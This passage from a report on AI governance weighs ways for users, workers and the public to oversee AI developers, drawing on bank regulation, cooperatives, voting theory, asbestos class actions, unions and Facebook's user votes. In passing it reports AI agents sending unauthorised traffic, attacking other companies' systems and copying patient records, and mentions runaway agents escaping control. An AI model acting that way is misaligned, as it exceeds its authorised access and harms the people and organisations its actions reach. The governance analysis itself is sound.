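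These numbers would show whether checking is falling behind, but, as the proposal acknowledges, a long review can still be a bad one. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from agents that later attacked other companies' systems, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A rule that depended on unresolved findings would have had no effect in May unless somebody had recognised the traffic as a finding. Transferring control over an AI developer would therefore require much more judgement than applying a capital ratio.

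Finally, a deposit insurer loses money when a bank fails. No fund compensates patients whose records an AI agent copies, so a body that represented them would lose no money by overlooking the danger. Its members would need some other reason to be careful, such as the risk of dismissal.

### Capture and a third party at the table

Overseers can come to serve the company they oversee because they depend on it for information and talk to its staff every day, but rarely hear from the people they are protecting. Bribery is seldom the cause. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the people able to supervise an AI laboratory have often worked for one or will in the future.

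Anyone appointed to watch the overseer would need watching too. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different arrangement, tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group would join the regulator and the company as a third party. It would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the other two, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company under the relevant law. A company that wanted to escape a rule would have to win over the group as well as the regulator, and the group could expose or prosecute whatever the regulator let pass.

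Most of the benefit comes from the group's right to information. Suppose a regulator overlooks one serious problem in three. If the group is equally good and judges the evidence independently, both will miss only one problem in nine. If the group sees only the regulator's conclusions, both will still miss about one in three. The same is true if they hire their staff from the same few laboratories and share their blind spots.

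Companies can capture a public-interest group too, and a group that raises money by fighting may reject a sensible compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the position to be contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become too lenient. But a rival outside the oversight process cannot easily show what the current group has allowed. Fixed terms and later publication of votes and documents would help.

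Under tripartism, a patients' group with the same information as Services Australia would have heard of the Medicare breach on 11 September 2026, 13 days before the public did. It could have objected when an official proposed that neither side should publish anything without the other's consent. But OpenAI's security team had already known for a month, and a group that relied on the agency's information could not have found out before the agency did.

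### Four tests

A monitor tries to please whoever can appoint or dismiss her, so it matters who chooses the body's members. If the developer picks them, the body advises the company rather than representing users. Choosing a member also means little if nobody can remove her for failing to act.

Who pays the monitor matters for the same reason. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions while Andersen approved its accounts, and neither firm survived the accounting scandal that followed. Industry funding is acceptable if the company being monitored cannot withhold it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where separate teams with their own managers and budget check the software that astronauts' lives depend on.

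Whether a representative body can form its own view depends on what it is allowed to see. American regulators let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and 346 people died in two crashes. A body that receives only a developer's published reports can learn no more than a user who has time to read them. To learn more, it needs test results, incident logs and internal objections, and the right to question staff without a manager present.

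Whether anyone has to listen to the body depends on what it can stop. *The Last Vote* (2025) calls for giving civil society and the people affected binding authority over language models. A power to stop is narrower than a power to manage, however. Rome's tribunes, for example, could forbid an official's act without governing the city. A body that could delay a release for a month would have a strong bargaining position even if it rarely used the power.

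### A golden share or a council

A golden share is a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. The British government kept one when it privatised the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1987, so it could block a foreign takeover. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in AI, includes a golden share for AI companies in its set of proposals, *Shared Code*. An outside organisation would hold the share and could pull an "emergency brake" if the company violated its mission in specified ways.

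In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to spread control over AI without publishing the most dangerous models for anyone to download. They suggested putting democratically selected boards inside large laboratories, or requiring public deliberation for every decision on certain topics. A trust could combine these ideas by holding a golden share and choosing its committee by user election or by lot.

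Users can authorise a committee and vote it out if it is elected, but not if it is chosen by lottery (sortition). A lottery does spare ordinary people from campaigning, and it gives companies no candidates to finance. A committee chosen this way has to be fairly large to resemble the population. A minority making up a tenth of the population has a 28% chance of being left off a committee of 12, but almost no chance of being left off a committee of 100. A hundred people cannot easily follow a company's daily work, so they would have to appoint a smaller group, which would reintroduce the problem of delegation.

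Even with a veto over model releases, the trust would learn only what the company chose to put in its request for permission. The charter would therefore have to give the trust a right to inspect the company's records. It would also have to define a violation clearly enough for the trust to act, but not so narrowly that the company could always avoid committing one.

The Collective Intelligence Project also discusses a perpetual purpose trust, the kind of owner that the clothing company Patagonia adopted. Its trustees must put a stated purpose before the interests of any particular group. This may protect a mission well, but it does not make the trustees anyone's representatives. Such a trust is also hard to set up once investors have rights that they would have to give up.

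The same proposals include a stakeholder council, a rotating group of experts and members of the public. It might have a seat on the company's board, or a contract with the company like that of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its decisions might or might not be binding. Under a binding contract, the council could overrule management on the questions it received, but if it only gave advice, the company could ignore it without legal consequences.

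One suggested use of a council is to let companies refer contentious issues to it when those issues distract them from their main work. That could produce thoughtful decisions about how a chatbot should discuss politics, but a company would be less likely to refer an embarrassing security incident, so a council meant to monitor would have to set its own agenda. A council member with a seat on the company's board would have access to confidential papers, but directors generally owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so she might be unable to tell the council what it most needed to know.

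### Directors from outside and a chamber of employees

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then told the *Guardian* that AI companies needed independent directors who represented society's interests (Milmo 2023, *'Guardrails are missing' AI firms need democratic oversight, says top expert*). He wanted "an inclusive set of people" on these boards. These directors would see what was going on and could act differently from regulators, whom he also considered necessary.

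His own articles emphasise boards less. In *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point*, written after the same crisis, Bengio argues that no single kind of owner is safe. Profit-seeking companies neglect the harm they do to others, investors can overpower a non-profit, and a government might use a nationalised laboratory for repression or war. He therefore wanted a regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community to share oversight. Shortly before the crisis, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) had proposed independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly with public money, to develop defences against AI systems that escape human control.

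In his remarks about directors, Bengio does not say who would select them. A company could appoint a respected professor who never objects to its decisions and call her the public's representative. Even if the public chose them, one or two directors could not block a release that the rest of the board supported. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* predicts that members of the public would be disruptive and that other directors might find them a nuisance at first. Public members are meant to cause some friction, but directors who find a colleague a nuisance can also start making decisions before she joins the meeting.

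In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas blame the defeat of OpenAI's board partly on its lack of legitimacy. On this view, people gave way to investors and staff so easily because nobody felt bound by the decision of a few appointed directors. That may be part of the explanation, but Microsoft had also offered jobs to the employees who were threatening to leave. An elected board would have faced the same threat, and it is uncertain whether a popular mandate would have persuaded the employees to stay.

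The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes that employees elect a second chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She compares today's company to a Britain governed by the House of Lords with no House of Commons. Her proposal goes further than codetermination in Germany, where employees elect half the supervisory board of the largest companies but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has the tie-breaking vote.

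Ferreras's main argument is that employees learn of a problem while there is still time to change the design, whereas regulators learn too late. Regulators can write rules for seat belts because they know what a car is for, but developers keep changing what AI systems do and even what they are meant to do. By the time a regulator understands one system, the company has moved on, so outside rules tend to be either too heavy or too favourable to the industry. Ferreras thinks whistleblower protection is too weak a substitute, because a company can offer departing staff generous payments to stay silent.

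Employees have better access to information about a developer than any outsider, though a large company can keep one team from knowing what another is doing. They are less convincing as representatives of everyone else. An engineer who owns $5 million in company shares and expects a delay to reduce their value by 2% would expect to lose $100,000 if the delay were approved. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that such financial rewards can make employees' interests differ from the public's. It recommends including support staff and testers as well as elite engineers, but contracted data workers would still have no vote unless the rules counted them as employees.

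Ferreras's chamber could stop a project that most of the staff thought reckless. But if the staff supported a project that put hospital patients in another country at risk, nobody in either chamber would answer to those patients.

### Votes for groups that a company can identify

Another approach is to extend shareholders' right to elect directors to other groups. Hayden and Bodie criticise stakeholder theorists for urging directors to consider everyone's interests while leaving shareholders with all the votes. A vote would let other groups decide for themselves what their interests are. Hayden and Bodie apply their two conditions, a strong interest and a reliable marker of who has it, to employees, platform workers, customers and social media users, among others.

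Employees at an AI developer do well on both conditions, and regular users come next. The company could require a minimum period of use to discourage people from voting through several accounts. Limiting the vote to paying customers would make fraud more expensive, but it would exclude roughly eleven users in twelve and might give an employer the votes for all the subscriptions it had bought.

"The community" is the hardest group to define. A company could identify residents near a data centre by their addresses, but their strongest interest may be in noise and electricity prices rather than the safety of a model. For the public as a whole, the closest thing to a membership list is the electoral register, which covers only one country's voters. Many people exposed to a developer's mistakes would therefore have no vote, however serious their interest.

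Each group would need its own seats, because on a shared ballot with one vote per person, a billion users would outvote a few thousand employees. Somebody would have to decide how many seats each group gets, and majority votes among directors who want different things can cycle, with every option losing to some other option. Users would also have little reason to study the candidates, although choosing a director once a year takes much less effort than monitoring the company. The elected directors would have access to the files, and users would mainly need to notice if those directors had done nothing.

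### A supervisor inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that these evaluators are auditors rather than supervisors, because they have neither independent funding nor the power to stop anything. They propose that all participating laboratories pay into a common fund, and that an independent body run both the fund and the supervision. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

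The power to stop would cover a short published list of actions: training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. Supervisors could impose a brief emergency stop, which the laboratory could quickly appeal and only the independent body could extend. Supervisors would also have to record decisions not to act, which should make it harder for them to put off a difficult decision as FINMA did.

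The plan starts with a contract and leaves legislation for later. New York's banks similarly supervised one another through a clearing house, which could examine and expel members, before the law took over the task. A contract is quicker to set up than a law, but a laboratory that would lose years of work by stopping has a strong reason to withdraw. The binding stops would take effect only after enough laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind its rivals. Three of the four people who wrote the proposal disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may have a commercial interest in its success.

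| Proposal | Who chooses the monitors | Who pays | What they may see | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share held by a trust | Users, or a lottery | Undecided | What the charter allows | Decisions listed in the charter |
| Stakeholder council of the Collective Intelligence Project | Undecided | Undecided | Board papers, if it has a seat | Nothing alone, unless its decisions are binding |
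| Public directors | Undecided | Probably the company | Board papers | Nothing without a majority |
| Ferreras's second chamber | Employees | The company | Much of the daily work | Main strategic decisions |
| Votes on Hayden and Bodie's conditions | Employees and perhaps users | Probably the company | Board papers | Depends on the number of seats |
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | An independent body | All the laboratories, through a common fund | What an employee can see | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents |

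The supervisor does best on money, access and power, but users and the public have no part in choosing her. The trust's committee could have a much better claim to represent them, but it might see very little. The two would work better together. A committee of users, workers and citizens could appoint the independent body, read the supervisors' full reports in confidence and dismiss the body's leaders if they ignored serious findings. The committee would need a small staff of its own to check some of the supervisors' claims, though it would not need to understand every log file.

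### Expertise, cost and elected governments

People chosen by lot or elected by users could not test a frontier AI model, so critics may doubt that they could judge one. But courts do not expect jurors to carry out forensic analysis either. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone break into a hospital's computers, but whether a better coding tool is worth that risk is a question of values that technical knowledge does not settle. The Collective Intelligence Project notes that AI experts disagree on whether speed or caution would serve the public better.

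Technical questions overlap with questions of value, since choosing which dangers to test for depends on a view of what matters. Laypeople would rely on their staff to list the options, and a clever staff could steer their decisions. Hearing from experts who disagree, including the company's own, would reduce this risk but take longer.

The running costs are modest, but stopping a release can be expensive. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue expects a tenth of it to come from a new model. A month's delay would cost it about $400 million, nearly seven times the monitoring body's annual budget. If the release might cost users $12 billion, the delay would need at least a one-in-thirty chance of preventing that loss to be worthwhile. The cost to society might be smaller than the cost to the developer, because some of the lost revenue would go to competitors, but users would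 also have to wait for the model's benefits.

Oversight also has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. If six developers shared the $60 million equally, each would pay $10 million, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 2% for one with $500 million. A levy proportional to revenue would be fairer, but it would make the body depend on the largest developer for most of its income. Only a law could stop that developer from threatening to withdraw.

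Elected governments already represent the public, and they can tax, prosecute and make laws that bind companies which would never sign a contract. A council of users has a much weaker claim to overrule a company on behalf of people who never voted for the council. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports a Harvard specialist's view that company boards cannot handle catastrophic AI risk and that public governance is inevitable. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory also favours a public authority in one respect, since bank regulators represent depositors.

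But a government answers only to its own voters. The American government can regulate OpenAI far more easily than the Australian government can, yet an Australian patient has no vote in the United States. Governments also buy AI systems and want domestic companies to win, so they may be reluctant to slow a developer down. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the regulator and give the representative body the regulator's information, a seat in the negotiations and the right to go to court. Parliament would then have to decide which organisation qualified for the seat, and the developers would lobby over that too.

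## Theory: whether one representative can serve groups that want different things

A programmer who wants a better model this month and a translator who expects to lose her job to it would give a representative opposite instructions. The divergence of their interests is the degree to which they would want different decisions. Firms owned by their customers, suppliers or employees offer some evidence of how much divergence a group can tolerate, because the members have to run a business together.

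### Shared control in cooperatives and partnerships

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, asked in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why investors own most large firms while farmers, customers or employees own others. A group that owns a firm has less reason to fear that the firm will exploit it. For example, American farmers set up their own fertiliser companies in the early twentieth century because they could not tell what was in the fertiliser sold by investor-owned companies. But owners also have to bear risks, supervise managers and agree with one another. Hansmann argued that the best owners are the group whose ownership leads to the lowest total cost, counting both that group's cost of owning the firm and every group's cost of dealing with it.

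Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, divided the drawbacks of collective decision-making into two kinds. Members spend time informing themselves, arguing, and building and breaking coalitions. They may still make a bad decision, because a majority vote follows the median member's preference rather than the average preference, and because members who know more or control the agenda can sway the result. Both problems tend to grow as members' interests diverge.

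Suppose that five users value stronger protection of their conversations at $0, $1, $4, $15 and $30 a year, and that it would cost $8 each. The protection is worth $10 to them on average, more than it costs, but they would vote it down because the median user values it at only $4. A company selling to them might provide even less, because if the user who values the protection at $1 is the closest to cancelling, raising the price by more than $1 would lose her. *The ownership of firms* (2018), a summary of Hansmann's argument on an economics blog, says that markets serve the marginal customer, while votes serve the median one, who is usually closer to the average. If the protection cost $3, the users would vote for it, but the company still might not offer it. Voting can therefore improve on the market even when people disagree, but it takes no account of how much the losing side cared.

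Hansmann found that when a firm has more than a few owners, they nearly always have very similar interests. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although several crops would spread the risk. Employee-owned firms usually belong to one kind of worker, such as the drivers of a bus company or the senior lawyers of a law firm. Leading law firms once commonly shared profits strictly by age, apparently to avoid quarrels over who deserved more, even though this removed any financial reward for harder work.

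Employees should be better at monitoring managers than scattered shareholders are, yet scattered shareholders often own large American and British companies. Hansmann infers that skill at monitoring does not determine who owns a firm, and that the difficulty of making decisions as a group matters a great deal. Even workers in the same occupation can want different things. A review of *The Ownership of Enterprise* gives the example of older workers, who may want their firm to take fewer risks than younger workers do.

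Hansmann himself calls this evidence casual, and he cannot say whether the arguing or the bad decisions do more damage. He also assumes that competition has eliminated inefficient kinds of ownership, but employees may own few large firms simply because they cannot raise the money. Shareholders are also less united than their identical shares suggest. Hayden and Bodie list pension funds, foreign governments' investment funds, founders' relatives and investors who have hedged their shares, who may all want different things from the same company.

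The comparison with monitoring is also loose, because owners have to agree on wages, products, investment and the division of profits, whereas a body that only checked an AI developer's safety would have far fewer matters to disagree about. Hansmann also notes that two or three partners with different interests often share a business successfully, for instance when one provides the money and another runs it. Three delegates representing users, workers and the public could bargain in much the same way, but unlike business partners, each would have to defend the bargain to millions of people who had not heard the negotiation.

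### A vote that nobody can win

Bargaining may fail, and the delegates would then have to vote. Suppose that an AI developer has finished a new model and the body has three options:

- A: release it now.
- B: release it now, with a levy on the developer to support workers who lose their jobs.
- C: delay it until it passes outside tests.

Users want the model quickly and would rather not pay for the levy through higher prices. Workers most want the levy and least want an immediate release without it. The public's delegate wants the tests and fears that the levy would make the government dependent on the developer's revenue.

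| Delegate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A | B | C |
| Workers | B | C | A |
| Public | C | A | B |

Users and the public prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Users and workers prefer B to C, so B beats C. Workers and the public prefer C to A, so C beats A. The group therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each delegate does. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the result depends on which two are voted on first.

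| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins. A developer that wrote the agenda could therefore get an immediate release without persuading anyone, by asking the delegates to choose between B and C first.

Delegates who expected this could vote tactically. If the first vote is between A and B, the users' delegate knows that A would then lose to C, which she likes least. She can vote for B instead, and B then wins both rounds. The chair would keep their power, since a chair who expects tactical voting can choose a different order. But users would learn from the minutes that their delegate had voted against their favourite option, and she would have to explain why.

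The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always give a consistent result and meet a few mild conditions, unless one person's ranking always prevails.

Legal scholars have used Arrow's theorem to argue that only shareholders should vote, an argument Hayden and Bodie call discredited. They reply that every system of government has to turn conflicting preferences into decisions, so having to do so cannot be a decisive objection to any particular system. Their reply is a persuasive defence of letting more groups vote, but the three delegates would still need a rule about who sets their agenda.

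Cycles are also less common than the theorem may suggest. If three delegates each ranked three options at random, a cycle would arise one time in 18. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes do not cycle when all the options lie on one scale and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If the delegates had to decide only how many weeks of testing to require, the one with the middle preference would prevail. In the invented case, the levy adds a second issue, money for workers, which makes the cycle possible. A body is therefore most exposed to cycles when it decides about safety and the distribution of gains and losses together.

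### One representative with several goals

A single representative of all three groups would avoid the vote, but the groups would find it hard to tell whether she had done her job. The economist Michael Jensen made this objection to stakeholder management in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argued that nobody can maximise two things at once unless someone has decided how much of one to give up for the other. A manager who must serve everyone without such a decision has no clear goal, so nobody can show that she has failed. Jensen wanted managers to pursue the firm's long-term market value instead.

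Jean Tirole, whose theory of bank regulation gives small depositors a representative, raised the same worry in *Corporate Governance* (2001). He pointed out that a manager can excuse nearly any decision by naming someone who gains from it. For example, a manager who overpays for another company because he wants to run a larger business can say he saved jobs there.

A representative of users, workers and the public to an AI developer could defend very different decisions by pointing to the group each one helped. She could say that releasing a model early serves users, that holding it back protects the public, or that trading her consent for a retraining fund helps workers. Her constituents could not tell from the decision alone whether she made it for good reasons or because the developer had promised her a job.

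The company-law scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout take a more hopeful view of this freedom. In a 1999 article they describe the board of directors as a neutral referee among shareholders, employees and others who contribute to the firm. If the board favoured one group too much, the others would become less willing to contribute. Hayden and Bodie object that a board elected only by shareholders has little reason to be neutral. Making the board independent of all the groups would remove that bias, but then nobody could dismiss its members.

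Jensen's own remedy does not transfer well, because the safety of an AI model has no equivalent of a share price that investors can check every minute. A substitute measure, such as the number of days a company takes to report an incident, could mislead. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job draw effort away from the rest. A representative judged only on reporting times might secure prompt reports of trivial faults and overlook a serious one that the company had not recognised.

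Goals can still be ranked without a common measure. The body's charter could require the representative to refuse any release while a finding that threatens lives remains open, and otherwise to keep delays as short as possible. She would have to defend an early release by showing that no such finding was open, and a reviewer could check her claim against the record. The ranking would stop her from appealing to whichever group suited her, although somebody would still have to make the hard judgement of which findings threaten lives.

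### Several representatives and one company

Separate representatives would each have a clearer job, but together they might have less effect on the company. Several principals, each with their own wishes, would be trying to influence one agent. Economists call this common agency, after the title of a 1986 article by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston.

Suppose an association of users can bring the developer $5 million in subscriptions for each week earlier it makes a release, and a trust acting for the public can charge it $4 million for each of those weeks. The developer then gains only $1 million a week by hurrying. If the overtime this requires costs $2 million a week, the developer will not hurry, although the users' offer alone would have more than covered the overtime. The two representatives largely cancel each other out, and the developer can do much as it would have done without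 them.

Separate representatives may also do too little about things that all their groups want. Suppose that a system for catching runaway AI agents costs $3 million and is worth $2 million each to users, workers and the public. Together they value it at twice its cost, but no group would pay for it alone. Each has a reason to hope that the other two will pay, so free-riding can return among their representatives.

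The economist Avinash Dixit used this reasoning in *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996) to explain why government agencies with many masters often have weak incentives. He suggested that incentives would be stronger if each master could reward or punish only the work that concerned her. A workers' representative, for example, might have power over retraining but not over security. This works for tasks that a company can do separately, but not for a single decision that affects everyone, such as a release date.

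The representatives could instead settle their differences first and present the company with one demand. That would restore their influence, but it would also bring back the vote over A, B and C.

### Asbestos victims and the need for separate lawyers

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of many, so American courts have had to decide how much the members of a group can disagree and still share one representative. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the class might have included millions of people. Each of them, or a family member, had been exposed at work to asbestos from one or more of 20 companies. Asbestos diseases can take 40 years to appear. More than half of the named plaintiffs were already ill and the rest had only been exposed, but all of them represented the whole class.

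The two sides had never intended to go to trial. They gave the trial court a complaint, an answer and a finished settlement, which fixed the payments for each disease and capped how many claims the companies would pay in a year. People who were ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who were well needed a fund that would still be adequate decades later. But the settlement did not adjust payments for inflation. After 40 years of 3% inflation, a fixed payment of $100,000 would be worth about $31,000 in today's money.

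The trial judge found the settlement fair. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless rejected this class, partly because the settlement gave "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" to the different groups. A court could not make up for this by approving the outcome, since nobody had bargained solely for the people who were still healthy. The majority also doubted that any notice could reach them properly, because many did not know they had been exposed, and some future spouses and children could not yet know that the case concerned them.

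The same conflict came up two years later in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp* (1999), and this time the lawyers also had a conflict of interest. Some of them had separately settled 45,000 other claims against Fibreboard, an asbestos manufacturer. Those claims would be paid in full only if the class settlement succeeded or the company's dispute with its insurers ended. The lawyers therefore had a strong reason to accept any class settlement that a judge might approve, even if they could have got a better one. Under the settlement they reached, Fibreboard would have kept nearly all of its net worth.

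The lower court had seen no problem because the settlement treated all members of the class alike. The U.S. Supreme Court said that equal treatment was itself a decision about who should get what, and that people who were already ill would almost certainly not have chosen it. It required separate sub-classes with their own lawyers. It also found a second division, because people exposed before 1959 had more valuable claims under an old insurance policy. The judges accepted that subdivision has to stop at some point but did not say where.

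Requiring separate representation can delay a settlement, and someone already dying of cancer could well be better off with a flawed settlement now than a fair one years later. In 1991, a committee of judges reported that the costs of asbestos litigation were nearly twice what the victims received, but Congress did not create the national compensation scheme that the committee recommended. In a partial dissent in *Amchem*, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the majority underestimated the need for a settlement and gave too little weight to the trial judge, who had made more than 300 findings of fact after five weeks of hearings.

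Victims of an AI accident could be divided in the same way. If OpenAI's agent had copied Medicare patients' records, some patients might have lost money to fraud within weeks, while others would have had to watch their bank accounts for years. A single negotiator could get more for the first group by giving up protection for the second. A body that only monitors a developer has less need for separate representatives, because it does not take away anyone's right to sue. If the body could also sign settlements that bound users, the reasoning in *Amchem* would apply fully.

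### How unions represent members who disagree

Workers represented by a trade union want different things in every negotiation, and American labour law lets one union represent them all, within limits. A union that wins majority support in a bargaining unit represents everyone in it, including workers who voted against the union. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, draws the unit around employees with a community of interest. It considers how similar their skills, duties, pay and hours are, whether they share supervisors and how much they work together. It may not combine professional employees with others unless most of the professionals vote for it. Research engineers at an AI developer could therefore refuse to share a unit with the company's support staff.

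Even a well-drawn bargaining unit has minorities, and a union can abuse its power over them. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944), a union of locomotive firemen refused to admit Black workers, even though it was their legal representative, and negotiated an agreement designed to push them out of their jobs. The Supreme Court held that a union with the power to bind a whole group must represent all of it without hostile discrimination. Courts call this the duty of fair representation.

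The duty still leaves unions a lot of discretion. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Huffman* (1953), a union had agreed to give new employees seniority for earlier military service, which moved some existing workers down the seniority list. The Court allowed it because a negotiator has to make compromises that help some members more than others. In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), the Court confirmed that a union breaches its duty only if it acts arbitrarily, discriminates or acts in bad faith. A worker whose only complaint is that her union struck a poor bargain will lose in court, but she can try to vote its officers out.

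Courts could be stricter about how asbestos victims were represented partly because the victims had no vote and often did not know that anyone was negotiating for them. An AI developer's employees resemble a bargaining unit, since they know who they are and can replace a bad representative. The public is more like the asbestos victims, and a duty of fair representation would protect it much less, because people cannot complain about concessions they do not know their representative made.

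### Which AI decisions are likely to divide the groups

Whether users, workers and the public need separate representatives depends on the decision. The classification below infers what each group wants from what it stands to gain or lose. These inferences are hypotheses, and opinion data could prove some of them wrong.

| Decision | Users | Workers whose jobs AI affects | The public | Likely result |
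|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety test results | Can compare products | Can question what their employer buys | Learns about the risks | Agreement |
| Reporting incidents promptly | Can protect their accounts | Can stop using a faulty tool | Can protect itself | Agreement |
| Independent testing | Want a reliable product | Want reliable tools | Wants fewer accidents | Agreement, until tests cause long delays |
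| Price | Want it low | May prefer it high if AI competes with them | Has little direct interest | Conflict |
| Access to risky abilities | Often want more | Divided by occupation | Wants limits | Conflict |
| Pace of new releases | Often want it fast | Want time to adjust | Wants time for checks | Conflict |
| Job loss | Gain from cheaper services | Lose income | Gains as consumers, pays as taxpayers | Conflict |

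The decisions at the top mostly concern information, which one group can usually receive without taking it from another. Those at the bottom divide money, time or risk among the groups. This distinction has exceptions. A report that describes a security hole in too much detail may help criminals, and an employee may fear that prompt reporting will put the blame on her. Agreement on independent testing could also end once the groups have to decide who pays for it.

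Workers are divided over job loss too. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines companies that adopt AI rather than those that develop it. It describes a conflict between shareholders, who gain when software replaces staff, and the employees who lose their jobs. If the savings look permanent, a board may decide it can afford one round of redundancy payments. The article adds that once a role has disappeared, the company may also stop considering the interests of the people who held it.

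If only current employees elect a representative body, workers who lose their jobs also lose their votes, and those who remain may benefit from the higher profits. A representative of workers would therefore need to answer to former employees for some years after they left, or the people who lost the most would have no say.

The table would need revision if, for example, surveys found that most users preferred slower releases, or opposed incident reports once they heard what the reports would cost. It also gives each group a single set of preferences, although a user who defends hospital computers for a living may want access to hacking tools that her neighbour wants restricted.

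### Narrow mandates, sub-groups and vetoes

The simplest remedy is to give one body only the tasks on which everyone is likely to agree, much as a farmers' cooperative sticks to a single crop. The body could demand test results, check incident reports and appoint independent testers. Its members would seldom face a voting cycle, and its constituents could judge it by a short list of duties. But someone else would have to decide about pace, price and jobs, usually the developer unless another body were set up. The body would also struggle to stay within its limits. If it found that a test needed another six weeks, it would have to decide whether asking for the extra time was part of testing or an attempt to slow the release.

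Sub-groups could deal with some of the conflicts. Users, workers and the public would share one staff and one right of access to the developer's records, but each would have its own lawyer and delegates when their interests conflicted. This follows the approach in *Ortiz* and has the same difficulty, which is deciding when to stop dividing people. Three yes-or-no differences, such as whether a person uses the product, whether it threatens her job and whether she lives in the developer's home country, produce eight sub-groups, and six differences produce 64. It would be sensible to separate people only where a likely decision would help one group and harm another, and to let a group that felt neglected apply for its own delegate.

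Separate chambers go further, because each can have a veto, as in Ferreras's plan. A veto protects a group that would always lose a majority vote, but each added veto makes it harder for any proposal to pass. If each chamber independently accepted four out of five reasonable proposals, about half would pass three chambers and about a quarter would pass six.

Hayden and Bodie regard deadlock as an ordinary problem of democratic government and point out that predictions of disaster have failed before. In 1979 Jensen and William Meckling expected codetermination in Germany to end with either the shareholders or the employees in complete control. Neither side took over, though Germany's system is not a pure test of vetoes because the shareholders have a tie-breaking vote.

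Giving each group a veto would also end the cycle over the new model, but not neutrally, because the default when the groups disagree would matter as much as the agenda did. If the developer may release the model unless all three groups agree to stop it, the users' delegate will block every alternative to A, so A will stand. If the developer first needs the consent of all three groups, the public's delegate will refuse both kinds of release, so C will stand.

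A charter could soften this by letting any one group impose a 60-day delay, which would lapse unless two of the three groups renewed it. The renewal vote could not cycle, because it would have only two options, release or further delay. In the invented case, workers and the public would renew the delay until the model had passed its tests. Workers would be voting for their second choice, because limiting the vote to those options would rule out their first, the levy.

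## Records of participation: how many people act when invited

A body that represents users, workers or the public needs some of them to take part, if only to choose its members. Between 2009 and 2012 Facebook let its users vote on the rules for handling their data, and almost none did. Company elections, compensation schemes and government consultations on AI have also produced records of who responded. Some of these records cover periods when taking part became harder or more rewarding, and they help explain why people stay away.

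### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009 Facebook gave itself the right to keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. Users and privacy groups protested, so the company backed down and promised users a say in future changes. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos reconstructed the procedure in *A Democracy called Facebook?*. Facebook would post a draft and allow 30 days for comments. If more than 7,000 comments came in, users had seven days to vote. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users (those who had logged on in the previous 30 days) voted, and advisory otherwise.

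| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 200 million | about 640,000 | 0.32% | about 75% for Facebook's proposal |
| June 2012 | about 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against |
| December 2012 | about 1.06 billion | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against |

Facebook adopted its own proposal after every vote. It held the 2009 vote, on new terms that included the voting system, without the comment stage. Turnout was about a hundredth of what the turnout rule required, but Facebook said it would treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*. Facebook applied the rule in 2012, when voters disagreed with the company.

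The June 2012 proposal would, among other things, let Facebook keep data collected by advertisers for longer than 180 days. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reported that the company put the changes into effect within hours of the vote closing. The December proposal allowed Facebook to share data with Instagram, which it had recently bought, and abolished user voting. Users could accept the whole package or keep the old documents. Burke (2012), in *Facebook site governance vote closes, announcement on changes to follow*, reports 589,141 votes for the old documents and 79,731 for the new ones.

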